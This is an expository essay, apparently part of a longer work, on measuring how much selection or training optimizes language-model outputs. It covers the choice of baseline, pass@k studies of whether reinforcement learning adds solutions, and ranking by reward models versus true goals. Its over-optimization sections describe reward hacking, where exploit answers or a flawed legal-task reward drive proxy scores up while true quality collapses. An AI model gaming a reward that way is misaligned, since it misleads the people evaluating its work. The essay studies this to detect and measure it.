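Most of the scores so far compare an answer with unselected output from the same base model. But outcome bits can use any baseline distribution, and the choice of baseline can change the score far more than the quality of the answer does. An evaluator could treat every string of tokens as equally likely, or use a different model, temperature or prompt.

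### Counting every string

Take all strings of exactly 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000^100 of them, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 100 × log₂ 50,000, or about 1,561. If all the strings are equally likely and 2^200 of them are at least as good as a given answer, the answer scores

1,561 − 200 = 1,361 bits.

An output gets nearly all of these bits for being fluent text. Suppose 2^206 of the strings are readable answers to the question. An output gets 1,355 bits for being one of them and the other six for ranking in the top 1/64 of them. A median readable answer would score 1,356 bits, so a very good answer scores less than half a percent more than a mediocre one.

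The total also depends on details unrelated to the answer. Doubling the vocabulary to 100,000 tokens multiplies the number of 100-token strings by 2^100. The same answer then scores more bits unless the number of good answers grows as fast, just as printing 0 scored more on a printer with more digits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an extreme example, a list of outcomes that starts with the laws of physics continuing to hold and then adds a huge number of ways of breaking them. If every outcome on the list counts equally, anything that doesn't break the laws of physics scores as a very strong optimizer.

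The commenter proposes weighting outcomes by how likely they would have been anyway. Impossible outcomes then have a probability of zero, so adding more of them doesn't change the score. For text, a base model can supply these probabilities, since it gives random strings of tokens almost no probability. If one in 64 of the base model's outputs is at least as good as the answer, the answer scores six bits, instead of the 1,361 it scores against random tokens. Both figures are correct for their own baselines, but the larger one includes everything the model learned in training, while the smaller one covers only the selection.

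People make a similar adjustment when they judge solutions, according to *Measuring Optimization Power*. They give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard. Yudkowsky thinks many people in 2008 saw no progress in AI partly because they compared programs with what comes easily to a person instead of with a generator of random noise.

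### Merging answers with the same meaning

Many strings have the same meaning, and an evaluator who cares only about meaning may want to merge them into one outcome. Whether this changes the score depends on the baseline. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the only possible outputs are eight strings that name four cities between them.

| City | Wordings | Total probability under the base model |
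|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.125 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.625 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.200 |
| Perth | 1 | 0.050 |

A verifier accepts Canberra in any wording, and four of the eight possible strings are wordings of Canberra. If all eight strings count equally, half are correct and a correct answer scores one bit. If the evaluator merges the wordings and counts the four cities equally, a quarter of the outcomes are correct and the same answer scores two bits. With the base model's probabilities, it scores three bits in both cases, because the four wordings have a total probability of 0.125 whether or not they are merged.

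When a ranking depends only on meaning, all the wordings of an answer tie, so the better-or-equal group contains either all of them or none. Merging them into one outcome therefore doesn't change the group's total probability, and an evaluator who uses the base model's probabilities doesn't need to decide whether "It's Canberra" and "It is Canberra" are one outcome or two. Merging can change the result if the evaluator counts outcomes instead, because answers differ in how many wordings they have.

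Merging wordings can lose information if the ranking also depends on style. Suppose the evaluator prefers the bare word "Canberra", which has a probability of 0.07, to the longer wordings. The bare word then scores 3.8 bits. If the evaluator merges the four wordings, it can no longer rank one above another, and the score drops back to 3 bits.

Treating different wordings of an answer as a single output can change the KL divergence even when the ranking ignores wording. The model that always gave one particular median-quality answer had a divergence of 40 bits because the base model gave that answer a probability of 2^−40. If all the wordings of that answer have a combined probability of 1/1,024 under the base model, merging them cuts the divergence to ten bits but leaves the outcome score at one bit.

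### Choosing a base model

When a model's probabilities define how likely each output is, the score depends on which model is used. Suppose a pretrained model, which has had only the first stage of training, produces an answer at least as good as the one being scored once in 1,024 tries. An instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, does so once in four. The answer scores ten bits against the pretrained model and two against the tuned one. The eight-bit difference is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two success rates, and one can attribute it to the tuning.

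Dividing the credit becomes harder when there are several contributions. Suppose the user can also add a hint to the prompt, with these results:

| Model | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1/1,024 (10 bits) | 1/64 (6 bits) |
| Instruction-tuned | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |

The hint adds four bits with the pretrained model but only one with the tuned model. Tuning adds eight bits without the hint and five with it. Together they add nine bits in either order, but each one's share depends on which comes first.

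Whether to include the hint in the baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator who wants to measure only the selection among finished answers should use the same prompt for the baseline, including the hint. But if the user tried 50 prompts and kept the one that worked best, a baseline with that prompt leaves the search for it out of the measurement. To include that search, the evaluator would have to compare the answer with what an ordinary prompt produces.

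Training raises a further problem because it happens once but affects every later answer. If tuning is worth eight bits per prompt, the answers to 1,000 independent prompts contain 8,000 bits from a single training run. Yudkowsky points out a similar ambiguity with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers made a one-time effort, but the program had to optimize every game separately.

Sampling settings also affect the score. In the earlier example with four possible next words, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made "that" about a quarter as likely, which would add two bits to its score if it were the best word. Many systems also use *top-p* sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, that set would contain "all", "the" and "your" in the example. The word "that" would then be impossible, and its score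 would be infinite if it were the best word.

The length limit can also change the result. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. On problems where the trained models did better with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, their average success rate was 68%, compared with 44% for the starting models. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. Many of their failures at the short limit were unfinished answers, so a baseline with that limit makes a correct answer look rarer than it would be if the model had room to finish.

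### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

The most disputed choice is between the model before reinforcement learning and the model after it. In the usual method for math and programming, the model attempts each problem several times, a verifier checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the original model could occasionally produce the same solutions, they have a finite and perhaps modest number of outcome bits. If it could not, no amount of sampling from it would find them.

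Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a problem on which each sample succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a correct answer has −log₂ p outcome bits. Averaging over problems can hide opposite changes. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 1/4 to 0.95 and lowers it on another from 1/64 to 1/10,000. Average pass@1 rises from 13% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 51%. A correct answer to the easier problem drops from 2 bits to 0.07, while one to the harder problem rises from 6 to 13.3.

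Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models. The trained models did better with one sample, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. In one experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems.

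| Test | Samples per problem | Base model | After 150 training steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 28.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 1 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| MATH500 | 256 | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH500 with 256 samples, but it fell behind with further training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest, the same base model solved 23 within 1,024 samples. A version trained by another group solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more frequent and loses some rare ones. However, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every sample count they tested.

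They also checked whether less varied output alone explained the loss. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better but still trailed the base model.

Later work supports much of this. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that trained models lost observed success on more questions than they gained. Yang examined 20 trained models and counted a problem as new if the starting model completed all eight attempts and got each one wrong. This criterion can include problems the starting model sometimes solves, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time. Even so, after subtracting the reverse cases, new problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the success rate on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, only 3.5% still counted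 as new after Yang resampled the answers or read the solutions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that Yue and colleagues count a right answer as a success, even though a base model can reach it by faulty reasoning. This is a real risk on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every sample count up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was none on a test with many physics problems.

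Changing the outcome can produce such a reversal by itself. If one in 16 of the base model's outputs has the right answer but only one in 256 also has valid reasoning, the stricter requirement adds four bits. But lucky guesses can't explain all of the original finding. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Wen and colleagues relied mainly on another language model to judge the reasoning.

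Other critics point to problems that the original model almost never solves. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 samples per problem, but the trained model solved such problems within 16 samples. It had learned to combine several rules into one step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

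They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to simplify logic circuits. After training on single-step simplifications, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long for the token limit, even with 1,024 samples. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 such circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 samples per circuit. The problems in both experiments are hard because their ordinary step-by-step solutions don't fit within the token limit.

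These results are compatible with training that only changes the probabilities of existing steps. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, and the base model takes each with probability 1/32. The whole solution then has a probability of 1 in 32,768, or 15 bits, and 1,024 samples would include it only about 3% of the time. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 1/2, the solution's probability rises to 1 in 8, or 3 bits. The base model could already produce every step, but it was very unlikely to produce all three together. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training on solvable subtasks builds reasoning paths that the base model lacked.

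The easier problems are essential because the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If it solves a problem once in 1,024 tries, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 0.8%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the model a teacher's solutions to a few problems near or beyond its limit before each round of reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Since the teacher supplied some of the solutions, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model can add new solutions.

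The evidence that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do is stronger for models that use search tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found no expansion on pure reasoning, but training let a 7-billion-parameter model solve more questions that required several searches in sequence. *KARL* (2026) reports that the best of two attempts by its trained search agent beat the best of 16 by the original model, and treats this as evidence of new capabilities. But 16 samples are only four count bits, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed far more samples to match the trained models.

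According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the answer may depend on how close the base model already is to solving the task. The question also needs a sampling limit, because every string has some probability unless a setting such as top-p rules some tokens out. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. A solution can therefore be new only relative to a limit, such as 1,024 samples, which corresponds to about ten bits. Plain sampling isn't enough to estimate the probability of anything much rarer.

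Outcome bits measure how rare a solution is under whichever model the evaluator chooses as the baseline, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the solution is new. The trained model isn't always the stricter baseline. For the four AIME problems that only the base model solved, a correct answer probably has more bits against the trained model than against the base model.

### Is the default distribution the whole problem?

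A more basic objection is that choosing the baseline already requires knowing what the measure is supposed to reveal. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls finding the default distribution "the entire problem, basically", and compares getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in the desert. Getting one in the desert seems to take more optimization, and a baseline that makes tacos rare in deserts would give it more bits. But someone has to decide how likely a taco is in each place without the optimizer, which is close to deciding how hard it is to get one.

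Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, illustrates the difficulty of choosing a baseline with Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization, one could compare the actual route with random turns at each intersection. If Yudkowsky's own beliefs are the baseline instead, the arrival counts as few bits of optimization, because he already expects the friend to reach the airport in good time by whatever route.

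The baseline must leave out the fact that the friend is trying to reach the airport but keep everything else we know about cars and roads. Demski thinks this is clear enough in many cases but not in general, because it requires first drawing a boundary around the agent. The measure is therefore better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one. *Robust Constraint* describes the same dilemma. If the baseline describes a system that includes the agent, it already includes the agent's effects, and if it leaves the agent out, someone has intervened to remove it.

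Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, accepts the intervention. He proposed the controlled experiment that compares the same messy room with and without the tidying robot. The robot's score of 11 bits depends only on what would happen to the room without it. If the room were even less likely to become tidy on its own, the score would be higher.

This reply works well if the optimizer is a separate object that can be removed, such as a program that selects among a language model's answers. The evaluator can switch the program off, keep the model, prompt and settings the same, and draw as many unselected answers as the budget allows. Because the program and the model are separate pieces of software, the evaluator doesn't have to imagine a model without its goals or decide where an agent's boundary lies.

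However, this control removes only the selection, so the baseline still includes the skill the base model gained in training. To include reinforcement learning in the measured optimization, the evaluator needs the model from before that training, which the developer may not have released. Using a model with random weights would give roughly the uniform baseline, in which fluency accounts for more than a thousand bits.

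A model that searches while it writes is a harder case. It may try one approach, find an error and switch to another before giving its final answer. Even a single unselected sample then involves selection among approaches, and the evaluator has no separate search program to switch off. The evaluator could ask for an answer without written reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did to find AIME problems whose answers a model could guess. But this prevents ordinary calculation as well as search, so the difference between the two conditions can't be attributed to search alone.

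The control can also fail when the environment differs between runs. If the outcome comes from running a program, both versions have to start from the same files, data and network conditions. For an agent that sends emails or edits a shared database, the first run may change the conditions for the second. The evaluator would then need a copy of the environment that resets after each run, and the score would apply to that copy.

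Even a perfect control doesn't establish what the user would have done without best-of-64 sampling. They might have accepted the first answer, rewritten the prompt, switched to another model or asked an astronomer. The six bits come from comparing the selected answer with one unselected draw from a specified model. Measuring how much the selection improved the user's final result would require studying what users do without it.

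## Who or what ranks the outputs

The answer about the Moon has six outcome bits because one particular reward model scores one in 64 base samples at least as high. If the answer is clear and well organized but makes the common mistake of blaming the phases on the Earth's shadow, an evaluator could get very different scores by changing the ranking, without changing the base model, prompt or settings.

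| Ranking | Base samples at least as good | Outcome bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1 in 64 | 6 |
| Probability under the base model | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| An astronomer's judgment | 9 in 10 | 0.15 |
| Verifier that checks the stated cause | All | 0 |

Under the verifier's ranking, an output that fails gets zero bits because every output ranks at least as high. All four figures can be correct at once, so anyone who reports outcome bits also has to name the ranking they used.

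### Probable text and preferred text

Ranking answers by their probability requires no judge, and several popular sampling methods rely on the assumption that more probable text is better. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this ranking matches a reward model's. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on human preferences to generate 50,000 answers to 1,000 prompts, with 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They recorded each answer's reward and its log probability under the model before preference training. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship.

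The correlation between probability and reward is weak. If both quantities followed bell curves with this correlation, an answer with six bits when ranked by probability would typically have about 2.3 bits when ranked by reward. This estimate is rough because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, and the answers came from the trained model instead of the base model.

When Tan and colleagues compared the averages of large sets of answers, the relationship reversed, with a correlation of −0.93. The reason is that preference training aims at the tilted distribution, for which

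ln Q(y) = ln P(y) + r(y)/λ − ln Z,

where r is the reward and Z is a constant for the prompt. In a large sample from Q, the average of ln Q hardly varies. A set of answers with a lower average probability under the old model must therefore have a higher average reward. Raising the temperature moved the sets in this direction. Someone comparing temperatures could conclude that improbable text is better, while someone comparing single answers would conclude the opposite. Outcome bits rank single answers, so the correlation of 0.38 is the relevant one.

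### The ceiling on pass/fail scores

A verifier limits outcome bits because all passing outputs tie. If one in 16 base samples passes a test suite, the maximum is log₂ 16, or four bits, and failing programs have zero.

Suppose the user draws 64 programs and picks at random among those that pass, or among all of them if none does. The chance that all 64 fail is (15/16)^64, or 1.6%, so the average score is 0.984 × 4 = 3.94 bits. The selection changes only the total probabilities of the passing and failing groups, so the KL divergence is

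0.984 log₂(0.984/0.0625) + 0.016 log₂(0.016/0.9375) = 3.82 bits.

The formula that assumes no ties gives 4.58 bits, and there are six count bits. The differences grow with the number of draws:

| n | Mean outcome bits | KL bits | KL formula without ties | Count bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.58 | 1.67 | 2.65 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.58 | 6 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.56 | 8 |

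The ceiling falls as the base model improves. If 15 in 16 samples pass, a passing program has only 0.09 bits of optimization. To distinguish between passing programs, an evaluator needs a finer ranking, for example by running time.

A verifier can also pass incorrect programs. Suppose one in 16 programs passes but only one in 64 is correct, and every correct program passes. A quarter of the passing programs are then correct. As the user draws more programs, the chance of ending up with a correct one rises toward 25%. The selected program approaches four bits under the verifier's ranking but averages only 1.5 bits when programs are ranked by correctness. Drawing more programs doesn't help much after a point, but it doesn't make the result worse, because the verifier ranks all passing programs equally.

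### When the judges disagree

The choice of judge can also change which of two methods looks better. Bhatnagar (2026) demonstrated this in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One method drew 16 images and kept the one that a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) preferred. The other drew a single image from a version of the generator trained by reinforcement learning. People then judged whether each image matched its prompt.

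People found the trained generator ahead by 5.5 percentage points, and by 6.5 in a repeat with new images. On the first set of images, an automatic judge based on object detection gave a gap about twice as large as people found, and one based on a vision-language model gave no gap. The object detector, which resembled the reward used in training, missed more of the correct images from the untrained generator. The vision-language judge resembled the model that picked the images and accepted more of that model's mistakes.

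Both errors would affect outcome bits. A judge that misses correct base samples makes success look rarer than it is, so each passing output gets too many bits. Human judges were more consistent in Bhatnagar's study, where one pair agreed on 98 of 100 images and another pair on 93 of 100. But they were checking simple facts, such as whether a picture contained five objects, and people may agree less about the clarity of an explanation.

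### High bits under the wrong ranking

*Over-optimization* occurs when selecting or training for higher reward makes outputs worse by the standard people care about. The outputs then have many outcome bits under the reward model's ranking but few under the true goal's ranking.

Random errors in the reward model are not enough to make true quality fall as selection gets stronger. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer with 10 bits under the reward model then typically has 6.1 bits under the true goal, and one with 20 bits has 11.4. About half of the additional bits go to selecting for errors that raise the score, but the true quality keeps rising.

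The result is different if a few bad answers get very high scores. Suppose the reward model ranks answers correctly except for one in 1,000, which exploits a flaw. These exploits are worthless but outrank everything else. Best-of-n then has these results:

| n | Chance of picking an exploit | Mean bits under the reward model | Mean bits under the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
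| 100 | 10% | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 14.1 | 0.0 |

The true score peaks at about 174 draws and then collapses. The score under the reward model, the KL divergence and the count bits all keep rising, so none of them would reveal the collapse.

### Experiments with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimization directly would require many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized answers against each proxy and measured how the gold model scored them.

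They described the results with two curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in the average gold score. For best-of-n,

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. With best-of-n, the gold score at first rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, and the gain is gone at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the score falls more slowly, and the gain is gone when the divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula doesn't hold near zero divergence, where its slope would be infinite.

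Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

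*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 answers. After normalization, the standard model's scores for its own picks were the highest of the three, but the gold model rated those picks the lowest.

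Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, which treats the gold scores as independent draws from a bell curve, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, ln M),

where K is the divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes ln M, further divergence adds nothing to this limit. Each doubling of the data therefore supports about one more bit of divergence, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons supports about nine. In the experiments, the best gold score followed the square root of ln M closely, although ln M itself fitted almost as well.

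### When more candidates lower quality

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a larger n can eventually do harm. They put an upper limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a good alternative policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

C/n + √(nε²).

Here C measures how rarely the base model produces the answers that the alternative policy prefers, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on base samples. The first term shrinks as n grows because the draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because selection can make any answer, including those with the largest errors, up to n times as probable, so the mean squared error after selection can be as high as nε². If scores run from 0 to 1 and the typical error ε is 0.05, the second term is 0.1 for n = 4 and 0.4 for n = 64. At n = 400 it reaches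 1, the whole range of the scores.

This is a worst case, although Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss grows this way. In practice, the outcome depends on the reward model. They had the small language model Phi-3-Mini answer school math problems (GSM8K), college-level questions on math and chemistry (MMLU) and competition problems (MATH), then used each of four reward models to pick the best of 8,192 answers. The table shows the percentage change from the base model's accuracy.

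| Test | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion) | Llama (3 billion) | ARMO (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| MMLU | −5.6% | 7.6% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| MATH | 3.3% | 15.4% | 41.7% | 21.7% |

Every entry has 13 count bits and, by the no-ties formula, a divergence of 11.6 bits, yet the effect ranges from a loss to a large gain. The loss on GSM8K is about five times its margin of error, while the loss on MMLU barely exceeds its margin. The largest reward model was not the best on MATH, so size alone doesn't predict the result.

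Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious method, which limits how strongly a high score can raise an answer's probability. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models there, it did about as well as best-of-n.

### Whether equal nats have equal effects

OpenAI's remark that "not all nats are equal" was about best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect.

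They suggested the proxy score as an alternative, since both methods optimize it. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though they still differed somewhat. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it eventually reached a higher gold score.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured how much reward each nat buys. For the tilted distribution Q, which gives the highest reward for its divergence, they prove that the gain in average reward is exactly

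λ [KL(Q, P) + KL(P, Q)].

On two tasks, summarizing online posts and answering harmful requests safely, best-of-n stayed close to this estimated limit for up to 10,000 candidates. Three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of it at every divergence tested. The comparison used the same reward model for optimization and evaluation, so training produced a smaller gain per nat of divergence than best-of-n did, even on the proxy's own scale.

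The number of nats at which a model reaches a given score can also differ within a single method. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), a model trained on math problems reached the same reward at a lower divergence under a stronger divergence penalty. Gao and colleagues also got higher proxy scores for a given divergence by adding such a penalty, but saw no measurable improvement in the gold score.

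Participants in an online debate discussed the same question for much larger amounts of optimization. One argued that 30 nats of reinforcement learning could have worse results than picking the best of e^30 (about ten trillion) samples, because training might produce high ratings in a different way. The example used two correlated quantities, which we can take to be an answer's rating and its accuracy. Picking the highest-rated answer also tends to pick an accurate one, but training could raise ratings directly without changing accuracy.

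Suppose ratings and accuracy follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,000 answers by rating is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in rating and 1.62 above it in accuracy. Shifting one quantity by *a* standard deviations while leaving the other unchanged has a divergence of *a*²/(2(1 − 0.5²)) nats, so a shift of 2.98 standard deviations has the same divergence as picking the best of 1,000 answers by rating.

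| Change | KL bits | Bits at the average rating | Bits at the average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 by rating | 8.5 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Training that raises only ratings | 8.5 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| Training that raises only accuracy | 8.5 | 1.0 | 9.4 |

The example proves that equal divergence can have opposite effects, but not that reinforcement learning breaks the correlation in practice. Another participant expected training to strengthen the tendencies to be accurate and to please raters, with no clear overall difference from selection. They also doubted that the best of ten trillion samples would be safe. Gao and colleagues' similar curves fit this view at the smaller divergences they tested.

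A very small divergence can also be misleading. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a flawed reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, and the logged divergence reached only about 0.007. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any outcome's probability to √(KL/2). If the logged figure were the divergence of whole answers in nats, accuracy could differ by at most about eight percentage points between the two checkpoints, so a 17-point drop would be very surprising. Chance may explain part of the drop, but the figure may also be an average per token, in which case a 300-token answer would have a divergence of about 2.2 nats. Reported KL divergences are hard to compare unless it is clear whether they are per token or per answer.

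### Reporting bits under both rankings

A report could give the KL divergence together with the mean outcome bits under the reward model and under the true goal. In the example with exploits, the best of ten averages 4.2 bits under both rankings, while the best of 1,000 averages 10.8 under the reward model and 4.0 under the goal. The divergence alone limits the outputs' mean bits under any ranking, but it doesn't show which ranking they have improved under.

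*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports a similar measurement with raw scores. It compares reward models at the same n and measures how far the proxy score exceeds the gold score, which depends on how the two scores are scaled. Aminian and colleagues instead convert both the proxy and the true reward to percentiles among base samples, to measure how the proxy changes the ranking. If the proxy rescales the true reward without changing the order, best-of-n picks the same answers as it would with the true reward, and there is no over-optimization. If there are no ties, an answer at percentile u, written as a fraction, has −log₂(1 − u) outcome bits, so their percentiles contain the same information as outcome bits.

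An average can still hide a split between good and worthless answers. The best of 1,000 averages 4.0 bits, but 63% of the selected answers are worthless and the rest average 10.8 bits. The procedure almost never produces a moderately good answer. Reporting the fraction of selected answers that rank below the median base sample would reveal this split. Neither figure measures how much harm a worthless answer does, since both use only the ranking.

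Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the true goal. A participant in the online debate distinguished the trained reward model, a person clicking thumbs up or down, and a research group with unlimited time to study a single answer. Gold-model experiments mainly address the gap between the reward model and the clicks. If quick raters like the paragraph that gives the Earth's shadow as the cause, it could have six bits under the reward model's ranking and the raters' ranking, but almost none under the research group's.

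## Estimating the share of better outputs from real models

Whichever ranking an evaluator chooses, they still have to find out how often the base model does as well. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky conceded that we can't calculate exact optimization powers for the vast majority of real-world problems. He compared the measure to Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, which is also impossible to carry out but still provides a "gold standard". Language models are an unusually favorable case because anyone who can run one can easily repeat the unoptimized process thousands of times. The resulting estimate works well only for outcomes that are not too rare.

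### Counting fresh samples

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the scorer and the base model, including its prompt and sampling settings.
2. Draw N new answers from the base model, without selecting among them.
3. Count the new answers that score at least as high as the answer in question, including ties. Call this number k.
4. Take log₂(N/k) as the estimate of the outcome bits.

If 100 of 6,400 new answers about the Moon score 90 or more, the estimated share is 1/64 and the score is six bits.

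A second batch of 6,400 might contain 92 or 109 such answers. When hits are rare, a count of k hits typically varies by about √k, so the share has a relative error of about 1/√k. The error in the logarithm of the share is then about 1/√k nats, or 1.44/√k bits, which is 0.14 bits for 100 hits and 0.46 bits for ten. With ten hits in 10,000 draws, the estimate is 10.0 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.1 to 11.0.

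Precision therefore depends on the number of hits, and each further bit doubles the draws needed to get them.

| Outcome bits | Draws for 100 hits | Tokens, at 200 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6,400 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 102,400 | 20 million |
| 20 | 105 million | 21 billion |
| 30 | 107 billion | 21 trillion |

A small research group has the resources to measure ten bits this way, but not 30. For comparison, Google reported processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in 2025, according to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, Google would process the tokens needed to measure 20 bits in about a minute, and those for 30 bits in about 15 hours.

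If there are no hits, the formula gives infinity, but the sample still sets a lower limit on the score. The chance of no hits is (1 − s)^N, where s is the true share. For N = 10,000, this chance is below 5% whenever s is above 0.0003. With 95% confidence, the answer therefore scores at least −log₂ 0.0003, or 11.7 bits. The sample sets no upper limit, so the true score could be 12 bits or 1,000.

Generating answers is often easier than judging them. If an astronomer reads 100 fresh answers and finds none as good as the selected one, the 95% lower limit is only 5.1 bits. An automatic judge can read far more answers, but its mistakes limit how rare an outcome it can measure. Suppose one in 10,000 answers is correct, and the judge accepts every correct answer along with one in 1,000 of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 11 in 10,000, so a correct answer appears to have 9.8 bits instead of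 13.3. Sampling more answers would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

### Why the losing candidates are no substitute

The other 63 answers in a best-of-64 selection can't be used to estimate the winner's share, because the winner ranks first among the 64 however good it is. Without ties, its share of the pool is always 1/64, so the estimate is always six bits, the same as the count bits. Measured against the base model, over a third of such winners have fewer than six bits.

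A stopping rule causes the same problem. If the user keeps the first answer in the top 1/64, that answer is the only one of the M draws to reach the threshold, so the estimate from the pool is log₂ M bits. The estimate averages about 5.2 bits, while the true mean is 7.44 bits.

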